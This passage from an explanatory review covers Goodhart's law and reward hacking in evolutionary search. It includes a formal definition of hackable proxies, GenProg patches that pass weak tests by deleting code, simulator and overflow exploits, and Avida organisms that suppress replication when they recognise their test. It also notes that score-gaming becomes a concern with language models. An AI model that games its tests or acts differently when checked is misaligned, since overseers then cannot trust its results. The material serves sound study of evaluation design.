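Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. If a basketball coach picks players by height alone, the tallest will probably be good, but not as good as their height suggests. The same happens in the bell-curve version of M = G + ξ. Selecting on the proxy still helps, and a designer who knows the variances can correct for the overestimate by discounting high scores.

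In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes candidates outside the range in which the correlation held. The carbon model, for example, was presumably accurate for the arrangements the physicists had in mind, but not for atoms sharing a single point. This variant is harder to anticipate because data from ordinary candidates is of little help in predicting what will happen at the extremes.

Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that scores written answers. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good, but selecting for length will not make answers more informative. Krcah's towers are arguably another example, since making a body taller raises its centre of gravity without making it jump.

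*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes adversarial Goodhart as the case where adversaries try to game the proxy. GenProg's deleted file resembles this only superficially, because the candidate that deleted it had no goal of getting a high score. A random edit removed the file, and selection copied the result. The term fits better when the agent represents the score and acts to raise it, which becomes a real concern with language models.

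The variants can overlap. Sims's tall creatures could be an extremal case, because height mattered little until bodies became very tall, or a causal one, because falling speed has nothing to do with walking.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They work with policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A policy's return is the total reward it can expect. Let J be the return under the true reward, which represents the designer's goal, and J̃ the return under the proxy. The proxy is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

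J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

Moving from π to π′ raises the score but makes the result worse. If the set has no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

For example, a robot divides its time between walking, falling and resting. The true reward is 1 for time spent walking and 0 for time spent falling or resting. The proxy is the same except that it gives 0.5 for falling. A robot that walks half the time and rests half the time gets 0.5 on both. One that walks 40% of the time, falls 40% and rests 20% gets 0.6 on the proxy but only 0.4 on the true reward. The proxy is hackable because switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. Yet the best policy under this proxy is to walk all the time, as the designer wanted. A proxy can therefore be hackable even if the policy that scores highest on it is a good one.

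By the main theorem, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy in a large enough set exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial rewards, which give every policy the same return. The proof relies on return being linear, meaning that it is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy earns it. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some change in policy raises one and lowers the other. In the example, the robot can make such a change by swapping a little walking for a lot of falling.

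*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem with the assumption that the set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, the set must include some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. The theorem also assumes that the reward depends on individual states and actions. Krcah's first score, the maximum height over a whole trial, does not meet this condition unless the state includes the maximum height so far.

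The result can differ without an open set of policies. If the robot can only walk all the time, fall all the time or rest all the time, the proxy returns are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the true returns are 1, 0 and 0. A higher proxy return never comes with a lower true return, so the proxy is unhackable even though it ranks falling above resting. Under a second theorem, which the 2026 paper corrects, a non-trivial proxy of this kind exists for any finite set of policies whose visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line.

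Mitchell's 200-bit robot routes form a finite set, so the first theorem does not apply to them. The second theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but not that the designer's fitness function is one.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a less strict definition that Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It starts with a reference policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. The walking robot's proxy is not hackable by this definition, because walking all the time maximises it. Krcah's second score probably would be hackable if the reference were a creature that really jumped. This definition is often more relevant to evolutionary algorithms, since selection keeps pushing towards the highest score.

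### How often it happens

We can't tell from the definitions or the anecdotes how often evolved agents game their scores. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions and published 32. They were looking for surprises and did not count the experiments in which nothing surprising happened. The collection shows that these failures can occur in many kinds of problem, but its claim that surprise is common is a judgement by experienced researchers.

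These failures could be more or less common than the stories suggest. Researchers remember and retell the funny ones, which makes them seem frequent. But as Lehman and colleagues point out, papers usually report the final, successful experiment and omit the failed attempts before it. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. Dharna and colleagues extended the collection to other kinds of machine learning with 26 more anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, but again chose surprising cases.

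GenProg offers better evidence, because other researchers could examine everything it produced on a fixed set of problems. Its developers reported repairing 55 of 105 defects in real programs. Qi and colleagues checked all 414 patches behind that figure. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave correct outputs for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the defect. Only 110 patches were plausible and five were correct.

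They also checked patches from RSRepair, which searches at random, and from a third system, AE. For comparison, they built Kali, which can only remove functionality, for instance by deleting a statement or making a function return early.

| System | Defects tried | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
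| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

RSRepair's row is not directly comparable with the others, since its 24 defects all came from the 55 that GenProg had reportedly fixed.

The 304 implausible patches passed because the evaluator was faulty. Many test scripts checked only whether a program exited without reporting an error, and ignored its output. For libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of the 78 scripts worked this way, and 137 of the 155 accepted patches were implausible.

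Most of the plausible patches passed because of gaps in the tests themselves. Of the 110 plausible patches from GenProg, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion or early exit. Typically one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could pass by disabling the feature. One patch removed a faulty check for oversized numbers, which reopened an old security hole that let attackers run their own code.

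Qi and colleagues then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all plausible but wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it produced none. Extra tests led to good repairs in Weimer's stories, but closing a loophole improves the result only if the search can find a better solution.

The benchmark is also flawed, because in 36 of its 105 cases the developers had deliberately changed what the program did, leaving no bug to fix. Even without those cases, GenProg correctly patched at most two of 69 defects, or about 3%.

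These figures are better evidence about weak tests than about evolution. Random search and a system that could only delete code did about as well as GenProg, so GenProg's failures did not depend on many generations of selection. The benchmark also covers only one, unusually difficult kind of problem, and its failure rate does not apply to evolved robots or lenses.

In a retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), GenProg's developers Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues defend some of its imperfect patches. They argue that researchers now judge patches too strictly when they require a match with the developer's own fix. One GenProg patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server, limited a certain kind of tag to 127 values. The developer's fix had no such limit, but the program used only 30 tags, so the two behaved identically in practice. They also argue that deleting a feature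 can be acceptable if it closes a serious security hole while no human operator is available. These are reasonable points about what counts as a good repair, but they do little to change the 2015 counts, because Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed a defect for every GenProg patch they called incorrect.

Later researchers made correctness a more regular part of their evaluations. Smith, Barr and colleagues tested GenProg and another tool on 998 bugs and judged the patches with separate tests, so a patch could not succeed merely by fitting the tests that had guided the search. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) examined 84 patches for Java programs by hand and found correct repairs for only nine bugs. It also blamed tests that trivial, incorrect patches could pass.

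The distinction still matters for newer repair methods. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), language models wrote the patches, and two of the researchers inspected every patch that passed the tests. They measured precision as the number of bugs with a correct patch divided by the number with a plausible one. By that measure, GenProg's precision in the 2015 re-examination was two out of 18, or 11%.

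## When the test conditions become part of the objective

Better tests exposed GenProg's bad patches, but even a sound measure can reward the wrong behaviour. A candidate's score also depends on the test conditions, including the simulator, the hardware, the length of the trial and sometimes the other machines in the room. Selection favours candidates that suit these conditions, including any the designer doesn't know about.

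### Faults in simulators

Speed is a good measure of swimming if the simulated water behaves like real water. Some of the swimming creatures that Karl Sims evolved reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts quickly. Lehman and colleagues trace these speeds to the simulator's use of Euler's method, which calculates motion in short time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The resulting error is small for slow movements but grows quickly as they get faster.

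A weight on a spring shows how this error can create energy. Without friction, a real weight keeps the same energy forever. If it oscillates at ω radians per second and the simulator uses steps of h seconds, Euler's method multiplies its energy at every step by

1 + ω²h²

With time steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight oscillating on a spring once per second gains 0.4% in energy per step, while one oscillating ten times per second gains 39%. Sims's creatures had powered joints instead of springs, but they could also gain energy from numerical error if they moved fast enough.

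Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a different bug. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. After Sims patched both faults, the creatures he evolved moved in physically possible ways.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had similar trouble with soft robots made of many small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and move quickly across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

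In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. Good solutions had to put little stress on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

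A candidate's opponents can also be part of the evaluator. In a 1997 class tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, programs played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One evolved neural network won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

Several of these faults were noticeable because they produced impossible speeds or suspiciously quick success. An exploit that raised the score by 5% would have been much harder to notice.

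*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a simple evolution strategy to produce neural networks, each with about 1.7 million weights, that play Atari games. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 mutated copies of the current network, scored each copy on a single game and combined the best 50 into the next network. For Q\*bert, the paper reports three long runs, with each final network tested on 30 games that began with different random delays. The three networks' average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137.

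Lehman and colleagues describe the bug that made such high scores possible. If the player completed the first level in a particular sequence, the game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the player kept gaining points until time ran out. This raised the record for such systems from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers had not known about the bug. Another exploit used a known bug, in which the player lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and scored points for the kill, but the game did not count the player's own death.

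The best network's scores had a standard deviation of 433,050, well above their average, which is roughly what we would expect if eight of the 30 games reached nearly a million points and the rest scored very little. The exploit seems to have depended on the starting delay as well as the bug. It was a success if the designer wanted points, but it gave little evidence about whether the algorithm could learn the game that people play.

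Newer learning methods have the same problem. Dharna and colleagues report that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from rewards, can break the intended limits of their environments in ways developers had thought impossible.

### Real chips and stray radio signals

Testing candidates on real hardware avoids simulator bugs, but a physical test has conditions of its own. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose memory bits set the functions and connections of its small logic cells. A genotype of 1,800 bits configured a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip. The circuit's task, which many people thought impossible, was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a different steady voltage for each. The circuit had no clock, and each cell responded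 in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster tone took a tenth of a millisecond.

Each test consisted of five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An integrator added up the circuit's output voltage during every burst, and the score was

| k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts) | ÷ 10

Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero. With a population of 50, the last visible defects disappeared after about 4,100 generations. The run took two to three weeks.

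Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing the values of as many as he could without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 of the 100 cells had to remain active. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he fixed their values. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. A conventional design would have avoided such effects, but the score did not penalise them.

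The circuit did what Thompson wanted, but it had also adapted to the temperature and the region of the chip in which it evolved. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree range used during evolution, but unwanted pulses appeared in its output at 23.5°C and 43.0°C, outside that range. Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, although another member of the population was within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations there, the population had recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved the population back to the original region, the circuit that had been best in the new region scored lower.

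In an experiment by Paul Layzell, some circuits depended on equipment outside the circuit board. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes his attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular alternating signal, from ten transistors joined by programmable switches. The score rewarded strength of output, closeness to the target frequency, and steadiness of frequency, measured as the lowest sampled frequency divided by the highest. Random circuits were very unlikely to oscillate, so Layzell rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, to get the search started.

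Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits appear to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. The evaluator took 20 samples at intervals of 100 microseconds, so each test lasted only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough for that long. A longer test or turning off the computers would probably have lowered these circuits' scores.

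The real oscillators were fragile too. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In Layzell's earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope used to observe them, because part of each circuit ran through it.

Bird and Layzell see an advantage in this openness to the surroundings. A simulation's programmer has to decide in advance which signals exist and how sensors respond to them. The evolved radio used a signal that nobody had put into the experiment, and they argue that this is closer to how new senses arise in nature. Constraining the circuits would make them easier to understand but might prevent such discoveries, a loss that an engineer who needs a thousand identical oscillators would probably accept.

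### Organisms that stopped replicating during the test

The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria encountered this problem in Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs. Organisms in Avida can perform tasks on their inputs to run their code faster, and therefore replicate faster. Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve robustness to harmful mutations when mutation rates are high. Improvements in replication rate would have confused the results, so he tried to prevent them.

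After each mutation, the system paused and tested the mutant away from the rest of the population to see how quickly it copied itself. It removed any mutant that was faster than its parent and put the others back. Replication rates should therefore never have risen, but after staying constant at first, they began to climb.

Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating. They did not seem to replicate in the test, so the system let them through. Back in the population, where the inputs were different, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

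Lehman and colleagues compare this behaviour to playing dead in front of a predator. The test removed mutants that replicated quickly on its inputs, while competition in the main environment favoured those that replicated quickly on other inputs. A mutation that made replication depend on the inputs satisfied both forms of selection, without the organisms needing to understand the test.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment. Organisms could no longer recognise the test, but replication rates still improved because organisms evolved to use the random inputs to perform the speed-up tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its test. If it passed, it could leave copies in the main environment, and half of them would replicate faster. The system tested only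 new mutants, so exact copies did not have to pass a test.

Repeating the test would have only partly helped. If each mutant took ten independent tests, a mutant that performed the tasks half the time would pass all ten only about once in a thousand attempts, but one that performed them 5% of the time would pass all ten about 60% of the time. More testing would therefore have favoured organisms that performed the tasks less often and gained a smaller advantage.

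Ofria's final solution was to track replication rates along each lineage and remove, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This worked because it measured replication where the organisms were competing. An organism could no longer replicate at one rate in the test and another in the population, and a rare burst of speed counted against it whenever it occurred. But lineage tracking would miss any advantage that did not change the recorded replication rate. It also requires complete records of every organism, which are easy to get in a simulated world but rarely available outside one.

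### The reality gap

A robot controller selected for its performance in simulation can perform worse in the real world. Roboticists call this loss the reality gap. Simulators make evolution faster and protect expensive robots, but Lehman warns that they can leave out rare situations that matter for safety. For example, a robot evolved in a simulated building with only one floor might fall down a real staircase.

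In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how random noise in a simulator affects transfer to a real robot. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. They first measured its sensors and motors, then fitted a mathematical model of its movement, infrared readings and response to light. Evolution took place entirely in the simulator, which updated the robot's state every tenth of a second.

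The researchers evolved two behaviours. In the first, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the second, it had to reach a desk lamp from random starting positions at the other end of a larger arena. For each behaviour they made five runs with no noise, five with the level measured on the real robot, and five with double that level. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the Khepera and judged how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

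The match between simulated and real behaviour depended on the amount of noise in the simulation and was very good when the noise was realistic. Networks from a good simulation generally produced similar behaviour on the real robot, and Jakobi and colleagues never saw a case with no similarity. The results are encouraging, but the researchers judged the similarity themselves and did only five runs in each group. They also note that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than many other robots.

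Noise helps because it makes narrow exploits unreliable. Suppose a controller gets an unrealistic advantage whenever a sensor reading is within one unit of 500. Without noise, the controller could position the robot to get exactly 500 every time. If noise makes the reading vary around 500 with a standard deviation of 10, the exploit will work only about 8% of the time. A controller that behaves sensibly over a wide range of readings loses much less performance to the noise.

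Noise cannot reveal an error that affects every trial in the same direction. If the simulated floor has twice the friction of the real one, small random changes to the sensor readings will not produce a slippery floor. More noise is not always better, because controllers can evolve to depend on it. For example, a controller might rely on random jolts to free the robot from corners and get stuck when the real motors run smoothly.

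Jakobi went further in 1997 with what he called minimal simulations. These model only the features a robot needs for its task and randomly vary everything else so much that a successful controller cannot depend on it. This avoids the need for highly detailed simulations, which for a complicated robot can take longer to build and run than evolution on the robot itself. But the designer has to know which features the task needs, and controllers can still come to depend on an unnecessary feature that the designer models by mistake.

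Evolution can also begin in simulation and finish on the robot. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* suggests that this hybrid approach may offer the best compromise between speed and accuracy. Jakobi and colleagues cite an experiment in which controllers for a simulated Khepera worked poorly on the real robot but succeeded after a few more generations there. Thompson's circuit recovered in much the same way after he moved it. However, the last generations will adapt to the particular robot and room used.

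### Selecting for transferability

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux made transferability a separate objective. They thought the best controllers in simulation often scored well by exploiting things the simulator modelled badly. Their algorithm occasionally runs a candidate on the real robot and measures how much its behaviour differs from the simulation. It uses these trials to build a model that predicts the difference for candidates it has tested only in simulation. Selection then favours both a high simulated score and a small predicted difference.

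Suppose one simulated gait covers 2 metres, but the model predicts that it will fall 1.5 metres short on the real robot. Another covers 1.2 metres, with a predicted difference of 0.1 metres. Pareto selection keeps both because neither is better on both objectives, and the designer can choose the second. Koos and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that navigated a maze and on a four-legged walking robot. In both cases, about ten trials on the physical robot were enough to find effective controllers that transferred well.

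Lehman compares simulators to proxy fitness functions because each replaces an evaluation that would take more time or resources. The transferability model is another such substitute. Its predictions may be wrong for behaviours very different from those already tested on the real robot, and selection can push candidates towards these errors. The model can also lead selection to reject a gait that would work well in reality but that the simulator reproduces inaccurately.

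A behaviour can also transfer perfectly and still be the wrong one. Sims's tall creatures got their speed by falling over, and a real robot of the same shape would fall over too. Selecting for transferability can only detect differences between the simulation and the world, so it would not reveal this mistake in the score.

### Varied conditions and held-out tests

Thompson planned to make his circuits more robust by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and with varying supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so this would not slow evolution down. A circuit that scored 1 on a single chip and 0 on the other nine would average 0.1, far below one that scored 0.6 on all ten. Thompson hoped this would make a general solution easier for evolution to find than a specialised one, but he was not certain it would work. Researchers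 who train robots by reinforcement learning use a similar method called domain randomisation, varying properties such as friction and mass between simulated trials.

Varying the test conditions does not help if the exploit works in all of them. For example, ten chips in a laboratory full of computers might all pick up the same radio signal. An exploit that works only sometimes can also survive if it scores highly enough when it does work. The best Q\*bert network probably scored very little in most of its 30 test games, but its average was still about 16 times that of the next-best run. Scoring each network by its median game would have removed most of that advantage. However, a median also ignores rare disasters, so a designer who worries about those should look at the worst trials too.

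A held-out test checks the finished agent under conditions that were not used in selection. Lehman notes that evolutionary robotics experiments do not always include one and may test a controller only in the situations where it evolved. Good results in those situations are reassuring about them but provide little evidence of how the robot would behave elsewhere.

Held-out tests have to be large to rule out rare failures. If a robot's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n. After 100 perfect trials, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. This limit also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the robot will meet, so trials on dry floors can't establish how often it will fail on wet ones.

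A held-out test can also share a condition with the original test. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a set of signal-routing rules that seemed too small to work, but the set passed when researchers tested it on every possible input. Lehman and colleagues explain that it relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules, so that order supplied part of the routing logic. No new input could have exposed this dependence, but running the rules in software with a different evaluation order might have.

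Held-out tests become less reliable when designers use them repeatedly. Suppose a bad controller has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If 20 independent runs all produce bad controllers, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. A designer who selects that controller because it passed has made the test part of the evaluator, and needs new test conditions to find out whether the controller works.

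## Writing a score that guides the search

Held-out tests are only useful once evolution has produced a controller worth testing. Suppose a robot must find an object, pick it up and carry it to a nest, and the fitness function counts the objects in the nest when the trial ends. If one random controller in a million would deliver an object by luck, the first 100 controllers will almost certainly all score zero, and the algorithm will have to pick parents at random. Even 24,000 random controllers, enough for 240 generations of 100, would have only about a 2% chance of including a success.

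A score is sparse if it is zero for nearly every candidate. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2009) surveys the scores used to evolve robot controllers. It uses the term "bootstrap problem" for a search that cannot start because no early candidate has any measurable ability.

A shaped score avoids this by also rewarding intermediate steps, such as approaching an object or gripping it. But the designer has to guess which steps lead to the goal, and agents can evolve to exploit the reward for any of them. Lehman gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for every mess it cleans up and could score best by making new messes to clean up.

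### How much the designer has to know

Nelson and colleagues sort fitness functions into seven classes according to how much knowledge of the solution they contain.

| Class | Knowledge built in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Reproduce a human operator's motor commands |
| Behavioural | High | Drive fast and straight, away from obstacles |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Approach a wall, then a target on it, then the correct one of two targets |
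| Tailored | Moderate | Herd another robot into a goal area, with part marks for getting it close |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Deliver a peg from increasingly difficult starting positions |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Catch a prey robot that is also evolving |
| Aggregate | Very low | Push a ball as far as possible |

A behavioural score measures how the robot acts. Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada used one in 1996 to evolve a small wheeled robot that drove around a maze. At each moment the robot earned

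f = mean(v_L, v_R) × (1 − √|v_L − v_R|) × (1 − s)

v_L and v_R are the speeds of the left and right wheels, and s is the reading of the most active distance sensor, which rises near a wall. Suppose all three run from 0 to 1. A robot that circles with one wheel at full speed and the other at half speed has an average speed of 0.75, but the second factor cuts its score to 0.22. The third factor removes the reward for spinning the wheels against a wall. After 50 generations, the best robot drove almost perfectly. But the researchers had already worked out what good driving looks like, so evolution only had to find a network that produced it.

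An aggregate score measures what a robot achieves, regardless of how. Gregory Hornby and colleagues evolved a ball-pushing controller for the Sony AIBO, a four-legged robot dog, and scored it only by how far the ball ended up from where it started. This worked, probably because even a random controller sometimes bumps into a ball. The score was still a weak guide, so the researchers averaged it over several trials.

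Building more knowledge into the score does not necessarily help. In a box-pushing experiment from 2000, researchers tried four fitness functions. The simplest, which was the distance the box had moved minus half the final distance between the box and the robot, gave the best results. In their survey, Nelson and colleagues warn that this comparison was not statistically conclusive. They found few others like it and suspect that most failed experiments were never published, so their survey is a better guide to what researchers tried than to what works best.

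### Partial credit and staged tasks

Alan Schultz and colleagues used partial credit in 1996 to evolve a shepherd robot. The robot scored 100% if it drove another robot into a goal area before time ran out, a smaller fixed percentage if it left that robot within a set distance of the area, and nothing otherwise. The best controller succeeded in 67% of tests on real robots.

The designer has to choose both the distance and the percentage. If partial credit is 50%, a controller that always leaves the other robot just outside the goal scores as well as one that succeeds half the time and otherwise fails completely. More generous partial credit makes it easier for the search to start but reduces the advantage of getting the robot into the goal.

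A score can also rise smoothly as a robot approaches its destination, such as a lamp, on the assumption that closer is better. If the lamp is on the other side of a long wall, the robot may have to move away from it to get around the wall. Closeness is then a deceptive objective, because small improvements in the score lead away from the best solution.

Staged evolution begins with an easier task. In 1994 Inman Harvey and colleagues evolved networks that steered a camera across an arena towards a triangle on the wall, while avoiding a rectangle. For the first 20 generations, the score rewarded moving towards the wall. For the next 20, it rewarded approaching a single target, and for the last 20, it rewarded approaching the triangle and keeping away from the rectangle. The final networks could do the whole task. Each new stage started with a population derived from the best network of the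 previous stage, so any odd behaviour in that network would carry over.

Another way to stage a task is to keep the score the same and make the environment harder. In a simulation from 2000, a robot had to carry a peg out of an arena, and its score was the time left when it finished. It started with the peg in its gripper for 100 generations, with the peg directly in front of it for 400, and at a random position for the last 100.

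Stefano Nolfi had evolved almost the same behaviour in 1997 with a very elaborate score that allowed only one overall strategy. The staged experiment built in less knowledge, although its designer still had to know that the task could be learned backwards from the last step. There is stronger evidence for Nolfi's controllers, which succeeded in over 90% of attempts and also worked on a real robot.

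Opponents that also evolve can make a task harder without the designer planning any stages. Nolfi and Floreano evolved predator robots that scored higher the sooner they touched their prey, and prey that scored higher the longer they escaped. Both populations became competent within about 25 generations, but then their performance rose and fell in cycles.

Competition can also have a bootstrap problem. Andrew Nelson and Edward Grant evolved teams of robots that raced to find each other's home marker in a maze, and scored them on wins, draws and losses. If no controller in the population could win a game, the algorithm scored the distance travelled instead, with penalties for getting stuck. This meant the designer didn't have to decide in advance when to switch from distance to wins.

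### Penalties and hard constraints

A penalty subtracts points for something the designer wants to avoid, and its size determines how much good performance is needed to make up for the fault. In one obstacle-avoidance experiment from 2004, robots gained 10 points for each second of forward movement and lost 10 for each collision while driving forward. One second of driving therefore cancelled out a collision, and a robot that crashed once every 20 seconds would still gain a net 190 points in that time.

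Multiplying the terms makes it harder to compensate for a fault. Takashi Gomi and Koichi Ide evolved walking gaits for a legged robot with a score of the form

strides × (1 − motor overload) × balance × (1 − belly contact)

If the robot drags its belly constantly, the last factor is close to zero, and extra strides add almost nothing to the score.

Under a hard constraint, good performance elsewhere cannot make up for a violation. Vito Trianni and Marco Dorigo evolved groups of connected robots that had to travel together without falling into holes. If any robot fell in, the group scored zero; otherwise, its score depended on its worst-performing member. This rule can make the score sparse again, because early groups that cannot steer will often fall in. Trianni and Dorigo also tested every group in two environments without holes, where it could improve its score by learning to move.

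### Weighted sums

Designers often have several measures and need one score. Suppose six walking gaits have the following results.

| Gait | Distance (metres) | Energy used (units) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 |
| Q | 8 | 5 |
| R | 7 | 4 |
| S | 0 | 0 |
| T | 6 | 6 |
| U | 5 | 7 |

A simple weighted score is distance − w × energy, where the designer chooses w. Gait P scores highest when w is below 0.4, Q between 0.4 and 1, R between 1 and 1.75, and S, which stands still, above 1.75. Srinivas and Deb (1994) note that the solution to a weighted sum in general depends largely on the weights.

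Some reasonable compromises cannot win with any weight. One example is a gait that covers 4 metres for 3 units of energy. No gait in the table is better on both measures, but R beats it whenever w is below 3, and S beats it whenever w is above about 1.33.

The weights can also favour the wrong kind of agent. Partlan and colleagues' tool lets designers weight each measure of a video-game character's success, but they point out that rewarding survival doesn't suit some characters. If the designer wants an enemy that attacks the player regardless of its own safety, selecting for survival will produce unsuitable characters.

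### Pareto selection

Pareto selection compares candidates on each measure separately, so it needs no weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Q dominates T because it walks farther and uses less energy. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates, here P, Q, R and S.

Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced a widely used version called NSGA-II. For a population of N, each generation has five steps:

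1. Combine the N parents with their N offspring, so that a good parent cannot disappear by chance.
2. Sort all 2N candidates into fronts. The algorithm counts how many others dominate each candidate, and puts those with a count of zero in the first front. It then removes that front from the counts. Candidates whose count has now fallen to zero form the next front, and so on.
3. Fill the next parent population one front at a time, starting with the first, until a front is too big for the remaining places.
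4. Choose the least crowded candidates from that front. For each measure, the algorithm sorts the front and gives the candidates at the two ends an infinite crowding distance. Every other candidate gets the gap between its two neighbours, divided by the measure's range. The algorithm adds these values across all the measures.
5. Produce N offspring by crossover and mutation, using tournaments of two to choose parents. The candidate from the better front wins, and if both come from the same front, the less crowded one wins.

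Suppose the six gaits are three parents and three offspring, so N is 3. Two gaits dominate T and three dominate U, but none dominates P, Q, R or S, so the first front has four candidates for three places. P and S are at the ends of the front, so their crowding distances are infinite. Both measures have a range of 10, so Q's distance is 3/10 + 6/10 = 0.9 and R's is 8/10 + 5/10 = 1.3. The algorithm keeps P, R and S.

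The search has discarded Q, which walks 8 metres for half as much energy as P, and kept a gait that doesn't move. A population of normal size would have room for both, but the motionless gait would stay on the Pareto front because no gait can use less energy. The designer still has to pick a gait from the front at the end of the run.

The designer also chooses the measures, which Nelson and colleagues say takes considerable knowledge of the solution. In one experiment they describe, Gregory Barlow and colleagues evolved a flight controller that homed in on a beacon and circled it. For the first 200 generations, they selected only for getting closer to the beacon. They then used Pareto selection for 400 generations, with four objectives that also covered level flight and sharp turns.

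### Lexicase selection

An evolved program usually runs on many tests, and adding up its errors hides which tests it solves. Suppose three programs make these errors on three tests.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |

Selection on the total always prefers B, even though it solves none of the tests. A and C each solve one, and crossover between them might produce a program that solves both. If each test is a separate measure, Pareto selection cannot choose among the three, because none dominates another.

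Lexicase selection compares programs one test at a time instead of adding up their errors. Each time it needs a parent, it puts the tests in a new random order. It keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first test, then only the best of those on the second test, and so on. If several programs remain after the last test, it picks one at random. With these three programs, the first test always decides. A is selected if test 1 comes first, C if test 2 does, and B if test 3 does, so each has a one-in-three chance.

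This protects specialists, but it can overlook a good all-rounder. Suppose a fourth program, D, has errors of 1, 1 and 5. Its total of 7 is easily the lowest, yet lexicase never picks it because on each test some other program has a lower error. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) describes the general rule that lexicase can select only programs on the boundaries of the Pareto set, and D is in the interior.

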